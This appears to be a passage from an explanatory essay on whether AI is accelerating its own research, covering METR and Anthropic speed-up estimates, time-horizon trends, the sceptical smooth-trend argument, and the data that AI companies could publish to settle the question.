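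Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also derive a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's figures. They forecast that by some point in 2027, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. They also expect the intelligence explosion that year. METR's assessment supports the forecast of automation more directly than the forecast of an explosion, which also needs the return to research to stay high enough after AI replaces the human researchers.

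The uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that crossing it requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the reason. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In August, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Benchmark scores alone can't show whether the true figure is above or below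 2, because the estimate based on them has a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

### Task lengths that double every 3.6 months

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a measure called the time horizon. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimated the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

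A model with a 27-hour horizon is not necessarily 27 times as capable as one with a one-hour horizon. Ord notes that the horizon is somewhat like an average time between failures. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task.

| Time horizon | Chance of getting through an hour without failing |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 per cent |
| 27 hours | 97.5 per cent |
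| 270 hours | 99.7 per cent |
| Infinite | 100 per cent |

The next tenfold increase in the horizon would then require hourly reliability to improve by only about two percentage points. That improvement could be very valuable and very hard to achieve, but the horizon doesn't measure its value or difficulty. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. Ord says that it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing.

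The evidence for acceleration is that the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months, from about seven months (3.3-fold growth a year) in Kwa and colleagues' original estimate. The 3.6 months alone wouldn't show acceleration, because a constant doubling time means a constant growth rate. Part of the fall came with the arrival of reasoning models, before anyone had clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. A new training method can speed up progress without a strong feedback loop.

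Epoch AI found acceleration around the same time in three of the four measures it examined. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Recent training hadn't focused on those conditions, which may explain the difference. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

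METR's newest tests show a similar difference between kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But designing a useful evaluation resembles deciding what to research much more than solving a long programming task does.

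The trend in the time horizon doesn't show what software could do without growth in chips and spending, because both grew throughout the period. The horizon also measures how long tasks take a person, not how quickly AI completes them, so a longer horizon doesn't mean that rounds of the loop are getting shorter.

### The sceptical argument from smooth trends

Some sceptics cite smooth scaling trends as evidence against self-improvement. They argue that performance has risen predictably as training runs have grown, and that a real feedback loop would have bent the curve upwards. The strength of this argument depends on which past trend it uses.

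A curve of performance against computing power can't show how fast progress is, because time isn't on either axis. If AI helped a company reach every point on the curve in half the time, the curve would look the same. Better algorithms might shift the curve, but a smooth shift is as consistent with AI's help as with human research.

A curve of performance against time is more relevant, but it can also fail to show a feedback loop. Suppose ideas become twice as hard to find over two years, while AI doubles the amount of research that gets done. Performance keeps rising at its old pace, but without AI that pace would have halved. AI is therefore improving itself in the broad sense, even though the trend hasn't changed.

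Smooth progress over time is evidence against the claim that a strong acceleration has already begun. METR's assessment weakens Naam's version of this argument, but its lowest estimate, a pace of 1.1, would be hard to distinguish from no change.

A smooth trend can't rule out later acceleration, because a self-improvement loop that will eventually accelerate can look like ordinary exponential growth at first. To show that acceleration is impossible, a sceptic would have to explain why the returns must stay too low. Dettmers at least offers a mechanism, slowing progress in chips and transformers, but most of it depends on present engineering, which new designs can change.

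### The data that would decide the matter

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could collect and, in many cases, publish. Ord adds the time each round of the loop takes, particularly for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with automatic checking, and suggests that governments could require companies to report it.

| Missing data | What it would help to settle | What is public |
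|---|---|---|
| Training computing for new models, including post-training | How fast software is improving | Little since 2024 |
| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Whether software can keep improving on fixed chips | Outside studies, mostly of small models |
| Yearly research spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers | How fast research effort is growing, and AI's share of it | Total staff and some computing budgets, but no spending on AI researchers |
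| Extra research output from a slightly more capable model | Whether the loop is above the threshold | Staff surveys and indirect figures |
| Progress by teams with randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing | Whether a shortage of experiments will slow the loop | Small tests, mostly with AI agents |
| Length of a round | How fast the loop could become | Release dates, which are only a rough guide |

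Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap substitute for randomised experiments. Companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers thought extra researchers would help little without extra computing power, that would be evidence of a bottleneck, though its reliability would depend on their judgement.

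The figures that companies already publish are easier to collect but much less useful. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise in the amount of code its engineers produce "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a July note, METR (2026) suggests that the extra code might be worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as normal code. At that rate, an engineer who wrote 20 such lines in the time one normal line used to take would produce the value of one to four normal lines.

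The note also includes a guess that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before overall progress doubled. Staff surveys are a weak measure even of researchers' productivity. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options.

The companies already have some of the missing data. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic let it see, which includes measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the amount of computing used for each, and internal analyses of how much AI speeds up the work. Publishing growth rates and spending shares would reveal less about a company's methods than publishing those records, and would supply most of the data the calibration needs.
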